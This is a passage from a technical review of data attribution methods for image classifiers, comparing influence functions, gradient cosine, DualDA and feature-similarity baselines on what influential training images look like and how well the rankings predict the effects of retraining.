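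A second experiment with the same network tests more directly whether images that look alike have similar influence. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these, Koh and Liang looked for an imperceptible change to one training image that would make the retrained network misclassify the test image. They succeeded for 335 of the 591 (57%), and for all but one when they changed ten training images. Measured in pixels, the changes moved the training images by less than 1% of the average distance between an image and the centre of its class, but measured in the network's features, they moved them by about the full average distance. Two versions of a training photograph can therefore look identical to a person and have very different effects on the same test image. Ordinary photographs will rarely show this effect, because an algorithm designed these changes to increase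 the network's error as much as possible.

### Oranges for a lemon, a camera for a telephone

Kreer and colleagues ranked ImageNet photographs for Inception-v1 with their Bayesian influence function. The computation starts at the trained parameters and takes many small random steps. Each step combines the loss gradient on a random batch of training images, a pull back towards the starting point and some random noise. At each step the method records the loss on the training and test images. For Inception-v1, they ran 15 such walks of 1,000 steps each. With the sign convention used here, the score is the covariance

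$$I_{\text{Bayes}}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(L(z,\theta),\, L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\big).$$

Suppose that at four steps the loss on a test lemon is 0.30, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.36, and the loss on a training orange is 0.22, 0.25, 0.34 and 0.27. The two losses rise and fall together, so the covariance is positive (0.0024) and the orange is helpful. Kreer and colleagues instead use the correlation (0.96 here) for their picture rows, so that images with highly variable losses don't dominate.

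If the orange had more weight in training, the walk would spend more time at parameters where the orange's loss is low. If the lemon's loss also tends to be low there, the lemon's average loss would fall, which is why a covariance can measure influence.

Most of the top-ranked images looked like the test image and had the same label. The exceptions, all in the helpful part of the ranking, were oranges and apples for a lemon, a camera and appliances for a rotary telephone, other wire-haired breeds for a fox terrier, and other sea birds for a sea bird. The fruit, dogs and birds are close to their test images in both appearance and meaning, so they cannot show which of the two attribution follows. The camera is a little more informative because, although it and the telephone are both devices, they are less close in meaning than two breeds of terrier. Its lens may resemble a telephone dial, but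 the picture alone cannot show whether the network responded to that.

Kreer and colleagues also ranked the images with EK-FAC, the approximation to the classical influence function. Both methods ranked the same image as most influential for three of the four test images. But EK-FAC scored the oranges as harmful to the lemon, and the sign of the score also flipped in the sea bird example. The lowest Bayesian scores were about a tenth the size of the highest, whereas EK-FAC's lowest and highest scores were often similar in size.

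They suggest that both signs may be right at different levels of detail, with oranges helping the network recognise fruit in general but making it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. This would fit a network that learns broad categories before finer ones. The settings of their random walk may have been too coarse to pick up the finer distinction.

Their mathematics points to another possible reason. If the random walk follows a bell curve around the trained parameters, with covariance matrix $C$, the first two terms of the score are

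$$I_{\text{Bayes}} \approx \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top C\, \nabla L(z) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_{\text{test}}\, C\, H_z\, C\big).$$

The first term, which EK-FAC approximates, is the classical influence function with a constant added to the Hessian's diagonal. The second depends on $H_{\text{test}}$ and $H_z$, the second derivatives of the losses on the two images. In the last layer, this second term is never negative, because each image's loss is convex in those weights. It also doesn't depend on the training image's label, because the second derivatives in that layer depend only on the features and the predicted probabilities.

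The earlier test lemon has probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the training orange has 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. Their residual product is $-0.12$, which makes the first term negative if their features are similar and the curvature is the same in every direction. The matching factor in the second term, computed from the same probabilities, is about $+0.125$. The second term counts more as the random changes get larger, so large enough changes could flip the orange's score from harmful to helpful. That would explain both the flipped signs and the lack of strongly negative scores. This is a conjecture, because the expansion assumes a well-behaved minimum that deep networks don't have. Kreer and colleagues ran their image retraining tests on CIFAR-10 and not on Inception-v1, so the true effect of the oranges on the lemon is unknown.

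### Harmful lookalikes among flowers and food

In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) found lookalikes from other classes among the harmful images. They trained ResNet-50 on photographs of 102 kinds of flowers and a vision transformer on 101 kinds of food. The harmful images for a photograph of colt's foot, a yellow wildflower, included common dandelions and clematis, and those for a samosa included gyoza and apple pie. In both cases, the most helpful images resembled the test image in colour and shape.

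Colt's foot and dandelion are close in both appearance and meaning, since they have similar yellow heads and both belong to the daisy family. Clematis belongs to a different family, so visual resemblance is the more likely link. Samosas and gyoza are both filled parcels of dough, so meaning could explain that match as well as shape does.

They also trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. For a test 0, the most helpful images were other well-formed 0s and occasionally 6s, while the harmful ones included 5s and malformed 0s. For reading digits, a 6 is no closer in meaning to a 0 than a 5 is, so the helpful 6s suggest that visual shape matters. The malformed 0s show that an image can be harmful even with the right label.

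Mutual errors, where the model confuses each image with the other's class, could explain why the flowers and food were harmful, just as they explain why the dalmatian was harmful for a sheep. The 6s could instead have helped the 0 because the model confuses both with the same third digit.

Zhu and Cangelosi checked their scores against retraining and found linear datamodeling scores ranging from 0.43 for food to 0.50 for handwritten digits. Their scores therefore agree moderately with retraining overall, but are only weak evidence about any single image of a dandelion or gyoza.

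### Plastic waste that influences several classes

In *Limitations of Influence-Based Dataset Compression for Waste Classification*, Aberger, Brensberger and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-18 to sort photographs of waste on a conveyor belt into seven classes, reaching a test accuracy of 76%. They applied TracIn at four stages of training and collected the 50 most helpful training images for each class. Of these 350 images, 141 (40%) belonged to a different class from the one they helped.

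To put this 40% in context, one would expect only 50 of the 350 images to come from the class they helped if the scores had nothing to do with class. The expected numbers below are based on each class's share of the training set. Recall is the share of a class's test images that the network classified correctly.

| Class | Training images | Own-class images in top 50 | Expected by chance | Recall |
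|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 1,746 | 47 | 8.3 | 0.83 |
| Polypropylene | 2,310 | 38 | 11.0 | 0.69 |
| Polyethylene | 2,029 | 40 | 9.7 | 0.76 |
| Beverage cartons | 319 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| Polystyrene | 592 | 29 | 2.8 | 0.47 |
| PVC | 457 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Other | 3,028 | 48 | 14.4 | 0.81 |

Overall, the top images were about four times as likely to come from the right class as chance would predict. The exceptions were beverage cartons and PVC, where nearly all the top images came from other classes. Aberger and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance and overlapping class boundaries. Imbalance probably matters, since these are the two smallest classes. But overlapping boundaries don't explain the table well, because the network recognised cartons and PVC better than most other classes. It did worst on polystyrene, yet 29 of the top 50 images for that class were polystyrene.

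Gradient size may explain more, because TracIn tends to rank images with large gradients highly. A few hundred well-classified cartons could therefore rank below difficult images from much larger classes. In line with this, 89 of the 350 images were influential for more than one class. Just over half of these were thin foils and transparent plates, which look similar whatever plastic they are made of. Another 13% were overexposed white foam blocks with no visible detail, which ranked especially high for PVC. Such images may rank highly because their loss is large, even if they do not closely resemble the test images.

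Aberger and colleagues then trained new networks on the selected images. Test accuracy was 28% with all 350 images, 37% with only the 209 own-class images, and 35% on average with random sets of 50 images per class. The 141 images from other classes may have lowered accuracy because they were mislabelled. The paper describes the set of 350 as balanced between classes, which would be true only if each image carried the label of the class it was selected for. A PET bottle selected for cartons would then have been labelled as a carton. If so, the experiment does not measure the effect of these images under their correct labels, which is what TracIn estimates.

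### Shared backgrounds and wrong labels

*Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors* (Kabra, Robie and Branson, 2015) gives the clearest examples of influential images that share a background with the test image. It defines a training image's influence by adding the image with one label, then with the other label instead, and comparing the resulting predictions for the test image. To avoid retraining, it approximates this for boosting, a method that adds up the votes of many simple rules. Two images count as close if most of the rules, weighted by importance, give the same result for both.

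Kabra and colleagues applied this method to 28 categories of insects from ImageNet, using features from a deep network as the input to boosting. They then displayed selected misclassified images beside the four closest training images. In every case the common element was the background. They call this evidence anecdotal and add that background can be a sensible clue because many insects live only in particular habitats.

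The closeness measure ignores the training image's label, so it cannot separate helpful images from harmful ones. A close image pulls the prediction towards whatever label it has. When the classifier gets a test image wrong, a close training image would usually be harmful if it has the predicted class and helpful if it has the true class. On 12 datasets on fruit-fly behaviour, the measure predicted influence with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for plain distance between features and 0.5 for chance. But those data describe flies' movements, so they don't show how accurate the measure is for insect photographs.

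The insect photographs also had many wrong labels. A volunteer with insect expertise found ladybugs labelled as leaf beetles and damselflies labelled as dragonflies. If one of these ladybugs were influential for a test image of a ladybug, it would be listed under another class even though both images show the same kind of insect. Its influence would probably be harmful, because its features match the test image but its label conflicts. Wrong labels are more common among influential images than in the whole training set, because a mislabelled image tends to have a large loss and thus a large gradient. When Zhu and Cangelosi ranked handwritten digits by each image's influence on its own loss, they judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. One should therefore check that an influential image really belongs to another class before asking why it is influential.

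### Near-duplicates

Retraining gives stronger evidence about which single images have large effects. Feldman and Zhang retrained networks on random subsets of the training data, then listed the pairs in which a training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 0.15 and the networks had memorised the training image to some degree. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet.

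Pairs with an increase above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80% of the pairs fell below 0.4, and in most of these the two images looked very similar but did not come from the same set of photographs. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72% to 45%.

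They chose which pairs to display by taking training images at even intervals from a list sorted by influence, which is better evidence than a hand-picked gallery. However, they kept only pairs with matching labels, so their results cannot show what influential images from other classes look like. Near-duplicates also share pixels, learned features and class, so we would expect them to have strong influence whichever kind of similarity the scores follow.

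### Few test images and many candidates

The galleries of influential images from other classes cover very few test images. Koh and Liang show one fish, and Kreer and colleagues show four ImageNet photographs in their most detailed comparison. Kabra and colleagues chose their examples from the classifier's mistakes, where misleading backgrounds are probably more common. Researchers are also more likely to notice surprising matches. These examples show that a training image of a dog can help a model classify a fish, but finding out how often the most influential image comes from another class requires a count over many test images.

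Any count of influential images from other classes should be compared with the number expected by chance. For any test image in CIFAR-10, 45,000 of the 50,000 training images belong to another class. If attribution scores had nothing to do with class, the top five training images for a test image would include 4.5 from other classes on average, and all five would share its class for only about one test image in 100,000. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, about 99.9% of the training images belong to another class.

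Images from other classes can be common near the top of the ranking even when images from the test image's class are much more likely to score highly, because the other classes together contain many more images. If 1% of the images in the test image's class pass some high threshold but only 0.1% of the others do, then in CIFAR-10 that gives 50 of the 5,000 training images in that class and 45 of the 45,000 in other classes. Nearly half of the high-scoring images would come from another class.

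The large number of candidates also makes resemblances easy to find. If one image in 1,000 has the same kind of background as the test image, regardless of class, about 45 images from other classes in CIFAR-10 will match it. Others will match in colour, pose or outline, and a viewer who hasn't decided in advance what to look for can usually find something in common. None of the galleries of images from other classes includes matched comparisons, such as oranges with scores near zero beside the oranges at the top of the lemon's list. Without them, we can't tell whether the influential oranges look more like the lemon than other oranges do.

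## How often does the most influential image share the test image's class?

The answer depends on the attribution method, even for a fixed network and fixed images. For one small network trained on CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that the top-ranked training image belonged to the predicted class for 99% of test images when they ranked by gradient cosine. When they ranked by the influence function, the figure was only 10%, the same as choosing at random among ten classes.

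### Three tests for a ranking

Hanawa and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets. Two contain images (the handwritten digits of MNIST, and CIFAR-10), two contain text (questions and news articles), and two are tables of measurements (of vehicles, and of image regions such as sky or window). They trained a logistic regression and at least one neural network on each dataset. They ran every test ten times, each time training on a random part of the data, drawing 500 test examples, and scoring all the training examples against each of them.

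For CIFAR-10, the random subset had 5,000 images. Accuracy dropped sharply when models were trained on so few, so the models were first trained on the whole training set and then on the subset. The rankings cover only those 5,000 images, although the models also learned from the other 45,000.

The model randomisation test compares a score's rankings in a trained network with its rankings in a random one. Every gradient-based score had a rank correlation near zero between the two. Scores based on activations gave mixed results. The cosine between two images' activations in all hidden layers had a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST but only 0.09 for the small network on CIFAR-10. One likely reason for the high MNIST correlation is that even an untrained network preserves much of the pixel resemblance between digits.

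This test is easy to pass. The influence function passed on CIFAR-10 with a correlation of $-0.04$, even though its top images matched the predicted class no more often than chance. Random scores drawn separately for each network would also pass.

The identical class test requires the top training image to have the class that the model predicted for the test image. The harder identical subclass test uses networks trained only to sort images into two random groups of classes. If frogs and cats are in the same group, the top training image for a test frog must still be another frog. This test includes only test images that the network classified correctly.

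The table gives the share of test examples that passed. The "all data" columns average over the six datasets and their models, and the other columns cover only CIFAR-10. The small network has about 12,000 parameters. MobileNetV2 is more accurate and has 2.2 million.

| Score | All data, class | All data, subclass | Small network, class | Small network, subclass | MobileNetV2, class | MobileNetV2, subclass |
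|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | 0.10 | 0.06 | not run | not run |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 | 0.12 | 0.15 | not run | not run |
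| Gradient product | 0.701 | 0.403 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

The averages are a poor guide to results on photographs. Raw-input distance passes the class test 61.5% of the time on average, but this figure combines about 93% on MNIST with about 26% on CIFAR-10. Two handwritten 7s usually share many dark pixels, so searching MNIST by pixels returns nearly the same images as searching by class, whereas two photographs of birds may share hardly any pixel values.

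Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients because it did best on average. On the CIFAR-10 subclass test, however, cosine similarity over all hidden layers, which uses neither gradients nor labels, beat it with both networks.

### Matching the predicted label

The class test compares the top training image's class with the test image's predicted class, which may be wrong. On CIFAR-10, gradient cosine passed this test at a rate of 1.00, but the logistic regression classified only 35% of test images correctly. So for about 65% of test images, the top training image belonged to a different class from the object in the picture.

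The same arithmetic applies to the neural networks. The small network classified 72% of test images correctly and gradient cosine passed the test for 99%, so the top image shared the true class for 71% to 73% of them. For MobileNetV2, which was 89% accurate, the range is 88% to 90%.

Gradient cosine passes the class test so often because its residual factor strongly favours training images that share the test image's assigned label, which here is the predicted label. Picking a training image at random from those with the predicted label would give a pass rate of 1.00. A score can therefore have a high pass rate without tracking either meaning or appearance.

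### Why a few images top many lists

The low rates of the influence function and the gradient product have a different cause. Both are dot products of two vectors, one for the test image and one for the training image. Call these vectors $\phi_{\text{test}}$ and $\phi$. For the gradient product, $\phi$ is the loss gradient $g$. For the influence function it is $H^{-1/2}g$, which splits the inverse Hessian evenly between the two images. Either way,

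$$\phi_{\text{test}}^\top \phi = \lVert\phi_{\text{test}}\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert\,\cos(\phi_{\text{test}}, \phi).$$

The first length is the same for every training image, so the ranking depends on the training vector's length times its cosine with the test vector. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, an unrelated image $j$ is certain to outrank a well-matched image $i$ if

$$\lVert\phi_i\rVert < \lVert\phi_j\rVert\cos(\phi_{\text{test}},\phi_j).$$

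A very long vector can meet this condition even if its cosine is only slightly above zero.

Suppose a test lemon has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and a test truck has $(0, 1)$, so their gradients are orthogonal. The training set contains a lemon with gradient $(1, 0.1)$, a truck with gradient $(0.1, 1)$ and a mislabelled photograph with gradient $(5, 5)$.

| Training image | Product with test lemon | Product with test truck | Cosine with test lemon | Cosine with test truck |
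|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Mislabelled photograph | 5 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The mislabelled photograph has the largest product with both test images, but the training image with the highest cosine similarity is the lemon for the test lemon and the truck for the test truck.

Hanawa and colleagues found that, in the small CIFAR-10 network, the influence function and the gradient product chose only training images with unusually long vectors as their top matches, although very few images had such vectors. The same photographs came up repeatedly for test images of different classes. A reader looking at one of these matches might search for a shared colour or outline, even though the training image would also come first for many other test images.

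With the small network, the gradient product still passed the class test for 71% of test images. The residual product favours matching labels, so the gradient product could often select an image with the predicted label from among those with large gradients. It passed the subclass test for only 24% of test images, and a random image from the right group would pass 20% of the time if each group has five classes. The gradient product therefore mostly selected images from the right group but hardly distinguished the original classes within it.

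The gradient product did worse on more accurate classifiers. On CIFAR-10, its class-test rate fell from 1.00 for logistic regression (35% accuracy) to 0.71 for the small network (72%) and 0.26 for MobileNetV2 (89%). On MNIST, it fell from 0.87 for logistic regression (92%) to 0.30 for the convolutional network (98%). A weak classifier has a substantial loss on most training images, so their gradients are of similar size. An accurate classifier probably fits nearly all of them, so the few it still gets wrong have by far the largest gradients. Most classifiers in use today are closer to the accurate kind.

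### Relative influence

Relative influence, which Barshan and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies the cosine to the influence function:

$$I_{\text{rel}}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{test}}}\;\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1} g}}.$$

The second square root contains the training image's influence on its own loss. Dividing by it lowers the rank of images whose removal would change the network's outputs on many inputs.

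With the same gradients and a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.25 along the second, the inverse Hessian multiplies the two contributions by 0.25 and 4. For the test lemon, the training lemon's influence score is 0.25 and the mislabelled photograph's is 1.25. The training lemon's influence on itself is 0.29, while the mislabelled photograph's is 106.25. Relative influence reverses the order, at about 0.93 for the training lemon and 0.24 for the mislabelled photograph.

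This change raised the average class-test rate from 0.372 to 0.779. On CIFAR-10, however, relative influence scored only 0.12 with the small network and 0.13 with logistic regression, compared with an average of about 0.91 on the other datasets. Vector length cannot explain the low CIFAR-10 rates, because relative influence removes its effect.

Another result from Hanawa and colleagues suggests that the problem was in the computation. They also replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which is built from products of gradients. With the cosine, this version passed the class test at rates of 0.93 for the small network and 0.99 for logistic regression. But for logistic regression, the Hessian and the standard Fisher matrix are mathematically the same. The gap between 0.13 with the Hessian and 0.99 with the Fisher matrix must therefore come from how they estimated or inverted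 the two matrices, so the influence function's chance-level result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence against influence functions in general.

Removing the gradients' length also discards information. If a mislabelled photograph shifts the network's predictions for hundreds of test images, an accurate score should rank it highly for all of them. In that case the gradient product gives a fair estimate of the effect of one more training step on that photograph, while the cosine leaves out the size of that effect. Cosines make the top images look more sensible, but checking whether they also make the scores more accurate requires retraining.

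Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model becomes about the test example without them. The score is meant to credit examples that settle a prediction rather than those with noisy labels. It agrees with classical influence for single examples and differs mainly in favouring variety when selecting a whole set.

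### When the label no longer helps

In the subclass test, the residual cosine cannot distinguish a frog from a cat when both are in the same group. Gradient cosine still found the right original class for 43% of test images with the small network and 54% with MobileNetV2, compared with 20% for a random image from the right group. The rest of the gradient must therefore distinguish the classes to some extent, and it could do so by appearance alone.

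For comparison, distance between raw pixels passed for 29% of test images in the small network's runs. This distance does not use labels, so it can return an image from the wrong group, while gradient cosine will nearly always return one from the right group. A fairer comparison would search by pixels only within the test image's own group.

Hanawa and colleagues did not run this comparison, but their figures allow a rough estimate. With the small network, 71% of the nearest images belonged to one of the nine wrong classes. Since the groups are random, about four ninths of these, or 32% of the total, would still fall in the right group. Among test images whose nearest neighbour was in the right group, the share that matched the original class would then be

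$$\frac{0.29}{0.29 + 0.32} \approx 0.48.$$

The other test images are probably harder to match, so a pixel search within the group might score somewhat below 48%, which would still be close to gradient cosine's 43%. The subclass result for the small network therefore gives little reason to think that gradient cosine captures more than raw visual resemblance. For MobileNetV2, the better network, the same estimate is about 44%, below gradient cosine's 54%. Its gradients probably do contain information that pixel distance misses, but that information isn't necessarily semantic. It could be an outline or a texture that the network detects wherever it appears in the image.

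The subclass test also assumes that the network still distinguishes the original classes after learning only two labels. Hanawa and colleagues checked this by plotting the hidden activations in two dimensions. The classes formed fairly clear clusters for MNIST but only vague ones for CIFAR-10. In the table, the cosine over all hidden layers of MobileNetV2 matched the original class for 71% of test images, but the cosine over the last hidden layer matched it for only 32%. Information about the original class seems to fade towards the output, where the network only has to predict the group.

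This makes a low result on the subclass test hard to interpret. If a network treats frogs and cats alike when it predicts their group, a faithful attribution score won't necessarily rank frogs above cats for a test frog, so it could fail the test while describing the network correctly. Conversely, the cosine over all hidden layers may do well because it picks up differences between frogs and cats that don't affect the prediction.

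Both tests are also pass-or-fail. For a test photograph of a car, a truck counts as a failure just as a frog does, so the pass rates don't show whether influential images from other classes are close in meaning. Hanawa and colleagues deliberately merged the classes at random so that no particular taxonomy would favour one score over another.

### Newer benchmarks

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that does very well on the class test. A revised version of the paper, *DualXDA*, calls the score DualDA and compares it with eight other methods on 2,000 test images from each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (with ResNet-18) and Animals with Attributes 2 (with ResNet-50), which contains photographs of 50 kinds of animals.

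DualDA replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on the training images near the boundaries between classes or on the wrong side of them. The score for class $c$ then splits into one term per training image,

$$\tau_c(x_{\text{test}}, i) = \lambda_{ic}\, h_i^\top h_{\text{test}},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the feature vectors of the training image and the test image. The weight $\lambda_{ic}$ is positive or zero if training image $i$ belongs to class $c$, and negative or zero if it doesn't.

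On the animal photographs, DualDA passed the class test every time. The formula practically guarantees this because ResNet's final features are averages of ReLU outputs. The feature product therefore cannot be negative, and only an image of class $c$ can have a positive score for class $c$. For the same reason, DualDA can never list an orange as helpful to the "lemon" score. In the earlier invented example, the orange helped the lemon by lowering the score of their shared competitor, tennis ball. DualDA would count that effect under the tennis-ball score and leave it out of an explanation of "lemon".

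Most of the other methods scored below 0.2 on this test. Yolcu and colleagues name only three exceptions: TracIn, Arnoldi (an influence-function method), and Representer Points, which also splits the output of a refitted last layer. They tested gradient cosine too but do not name it as an exception. A rate below 0.2 would be hard to reconcile with the 0.99 that Hanawa and colleagues found for it on CIFAR-10. The datasets and networks differ, and the implementations may too. Until someone explains the difference, neither figure should be taken as typical of gradient cosine on photographs.

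No method scored above 0.8 on the subclass test with the animal photographs, and DualDA came second. It also came third on the linear datamodeling score, so a method that never treats images from another class as helpful can still predict the results of retraining comparatively well. DualDA's rankings are slightly inflated because Yolcu and colleagues chose its main setting separately for each test.

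They ran the comparison with Quanda, an open-source toolkit that Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) built to make such results comparable. It includes both of Hanawa and colleagues' tests, which it calls class detection and subclass detection, and a test for shortcuts. The toolkit classifies these as practical tasks and applies the label "ground truth" only to the linear datamodeling score. For subclass detection, Quanda can merge classes at random or into groups the user defines. A user could therefore group visually similar classes, which would make the test harder for a score that relies on appearance.

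The ready-made class and subclass benchmarks on Quanda's download page use MNIST. This dataset is poor for separating appearance from class because raw pixel distance passes both tests on it about 93% of the time.

### Should the top image have to match?

Hanawa and colleagues require the classes to match because a person who sees the label "cat" justified with a picture of a dog may conclude that the classifier is broken, even when its prediction is correct. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. This is a good reason to show users images of the predicted class, but it concerns how plausible the explanation seems rather than what influenced the network.

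Bareeva and colleagues give a reason more closely tied to influence, which is that same-class training images are more likely to help the model reach the correct decision. That is probably true of a typical image, but the class test uses only the highest-scoring one. CIFAR-10 has nine times as many images from other classes as from the test image's own, and the most helpful of these may help more than the most helpful same-class image.

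Suppose retraining showed that the most helpful image came from another class for 15% of test images. A perfectly accurate method would then pass the class test 85% of the time. Gradient cosine, at 99%, would score higher but be wrong about at least 14% of test images. Interpreting a high pass rate therefore requires knowing how often the most helpful image actually shares the test image's class, which neither Hanawa and colleagues nor Yolcu and colleagues measured. Feldman and Zhang's retraining experiments can't be used to find this rate either, because they kept only pairs with matching labels.

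Very low rates are easier to interpret. If the influence function's 10% on CIFAR-10 were accurate, the training image that helps the model most in classifying a frog photo would be no more likely to show a frog than a truck. The scores are much more likely to have been wrong.

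## Can visual similarity alone predict the effect of removing training images?

Visual similarity can predict much of the effect, but only when combined with class labels. Ranking training images by visual similarity, without using the classifier, can identify images whose removal makes a retrained classifier misclassify a test image. This works best when the ranking includes only images from the test image's own class. The strongest attribution method can cause a misclassification with far fewer removals.

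### Ranking images without the classifier

*A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023) used features from a network trained with MoCo (momentum contrast), a self-supervised method, which uses no labels. MoCo makes altered copies of each photograph by randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring it. It then trains the network to give similar features to two copies of the same photograph and dissimilar features to copies of different photographs.

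For each test image, Singla and colleagues ranked the training images of the same class by how close their MoCo features were to the test image's. The ranking uses no gradients, probabilities or other information from the classifier whose behaviour it is supposed to predict.

Closeness here is measured with an exemplar support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the test image (the only positive example) from the many training images of its class (the negatives). It scores each training image as $w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the image's feature vector and $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset. The training images with the highest scores count as closest. The weights are largest for features that make the test image unusual within its class.

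In an invented example, a test lemon has features $(5, 2)$, and most training lemons have a second feature near 0. One training lemon has features $(5, 0.8)$ and another has $(3.5, 1.9)$. The first is closer by ordinary distance, at 1.2 against 1.5. If the learned weights fall almost entirely on the second feature, the second lemon ranks first, because it shares the test lemon's unusually high value for that feature. In the experiments, ranking with the learned weights produced smaller influential sets than ranking by ordinary distance.

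### Measuring removal support

Removal support is the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained classifiers misclassify the test image on average. Ilyas and colleagues introduced it as "data support". Finding the true minimum would require retraining on an impractically large number of subsets. Instead, experimenters rank the training images with each attribution method and look for the smallest number of top-ranked images whose removal is enough. This number is an upper bound on the size of the removal support, since a different set might be smaller. A better ranking gives a smaller upper bound.

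Singla and colleagues first removed the top 1,280 images and trained five networks on the rest. If most of the five still classified the test image correctly, they recorded the support as larger than 1,280. Otherwise they tried removing 640 images, then 320 or 960 depending on the result, and kept halving the step size. The search required training 35 networks per test image.

They also measured mislabel support by relabelling the top-ranked images instead of removing them. They gave all these images the same new label, the highest-scoring incorrect class for the test image.

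### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The classifier was a ResNet-9, a small network with a test accuracy above 92% on CIFAR-10. Singla and colleagues chose 100 test images, 10 from each class. The table gives the share of these images whose classification each method could change from correct to incorrect. The number of networks used to produce each ranking is in brackets.

| Change to the training set | MoCo features | TRAK | Datamodels |
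|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 images removed | 23% (1) | 16% (20) | 23% (10,000) |
| Up to 1,280 images removed | 55% (1) | 28% (20) | 31% (10,000) |
| Fewer than 30 images relabelled | 47% (1) | 20% (100) | 50% (300,000) |

Removing up to 1,280 training images chosen by the feature ranking flipped the predictions for almost twice as many test images as removing those chosen by either of the other two methods. But 1,280 images are about a quarter of the 5,000 training images in a class. When fewer than 500 images were removed, the feature ranking only matched datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks.

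Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks were still clearly better than the feature ranking at choosing which training images to remove. In their own experiment on 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images chosen with datamodels was enough to flip the predictions for about half of the test images. The feature ranking flipped a similar share only when it could remove up to 1,280.

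For relabelling, the feature ranking and the largest datamodels differed by three test images out of 100, too few to say which is better. The feature ranking needed fewer relabelled images for 32 of the 100.

On ImageNet, Singla and colleagues tested the effect of removing training images on predictions for 30 images, using a larger network, ResNet-18. Removing images in order of the feature ranking flipped 4 of the predictions with fewer than 16 removals and 16 with fewer than 130, about a tenth of a typical class. TRAK needed many more removals, but it used at most four networks because its stored gradients already took up 160 GB.

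The ImageNet figures are also noisier, because Singla and colleagues trained only one network on each reduced training set. Their search keeps the smallest removal that produced an error, so an error due to chance makes the support look smaller than it is. This bias also affects TRAK's figures, so it cannot easily explain the large gap between the methods.

### Why relabelling is easier to predict

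The last-layer formula suggests why feature similarity did better at relabelling than at removal. A training image's residual is its predicted probabilities minus its label, so changing the label from class $y$ to class $c$ changes the residual by the same amount for every image. The gradient product with the test image falls by

$$(1 - p_y + p_c)\; h_{\text{test}}^\top h,$$

where $p_y$ and $p_c$ are the test image's own probabilities for the two classes. The factor in brackets is the same for every candidate, so only feature similarity determines which image is best to relabel.

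The effect of removing a training image, unlike that of relabelling it, depends on the image's own residual. The earlier test lemon had probabilities of 0.70 for lemon, 0.25 for orange and 0.05 for tennis ball. Relabelling any training lemon as an orange gives a factor of $0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55$. Removing a training lemon with probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 gives a factor of about 0.026, while removing one with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 gives 0.21. If these two training lemons have equal features, relabelling either one has the same effect, but removing the second has about eight times the effect of removing the first, even though a ranking by features alone would rank them equally.

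The example also fits the finding that far fewer images need to be relabelled than removed. But the formula covers plain gradients and the classifier's own features, while MoCo's features come from another network, so this can be only part of the explanation.

### Similarity within a class

Singla and colleagues also tried ranking the training images of all classes together, but this worked less well. One likely reason is that visual similarity doesn't distinguish training images that help a prediction from those that hurt it. The dalmatian that resembled a misclassified sheep was harmful, so removing it should make the sheep easier to recognise. A ranking by similarity alone would put such an image near the top and waste a removal on it. Restricting the candidates to the test image's class avoids most of these cases, but it uses labels as well as similarity.

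The main result is therefore about visual similarity among images that share a class. Because the experiment excluded images from other classes, it doesn't show whether visually similar images from those classes are influential, or whether visual similarity matters more than class.

Their comparisons also lack random removals from the same class, which would show how much of the effect comes just from losing up to a quarter of the class. Ilyas and colleagues did include random removal among their baselines, all of which needed more than 600 removals to flip 20% of the test images. Some of the effect of removing 1,280 images could still come from the number removed, and measuring that would require a design with matched removals.

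Similar images may also have more influence as a group than individually. If a training set contains 50 nearly identical photographs of a white cat, removing one changes little because 49 remain, but removing all 50 could make a test photograph of a white cat hard to classify. A similarity ranking tends to select such a group together, whereas a method that estimates the effect of each image separately may give all of them low scores. This could help explain the strong results for large removals, but it also makes those results weak evidence about any single top-ranked image.

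### What kind of similarity do the features measure?

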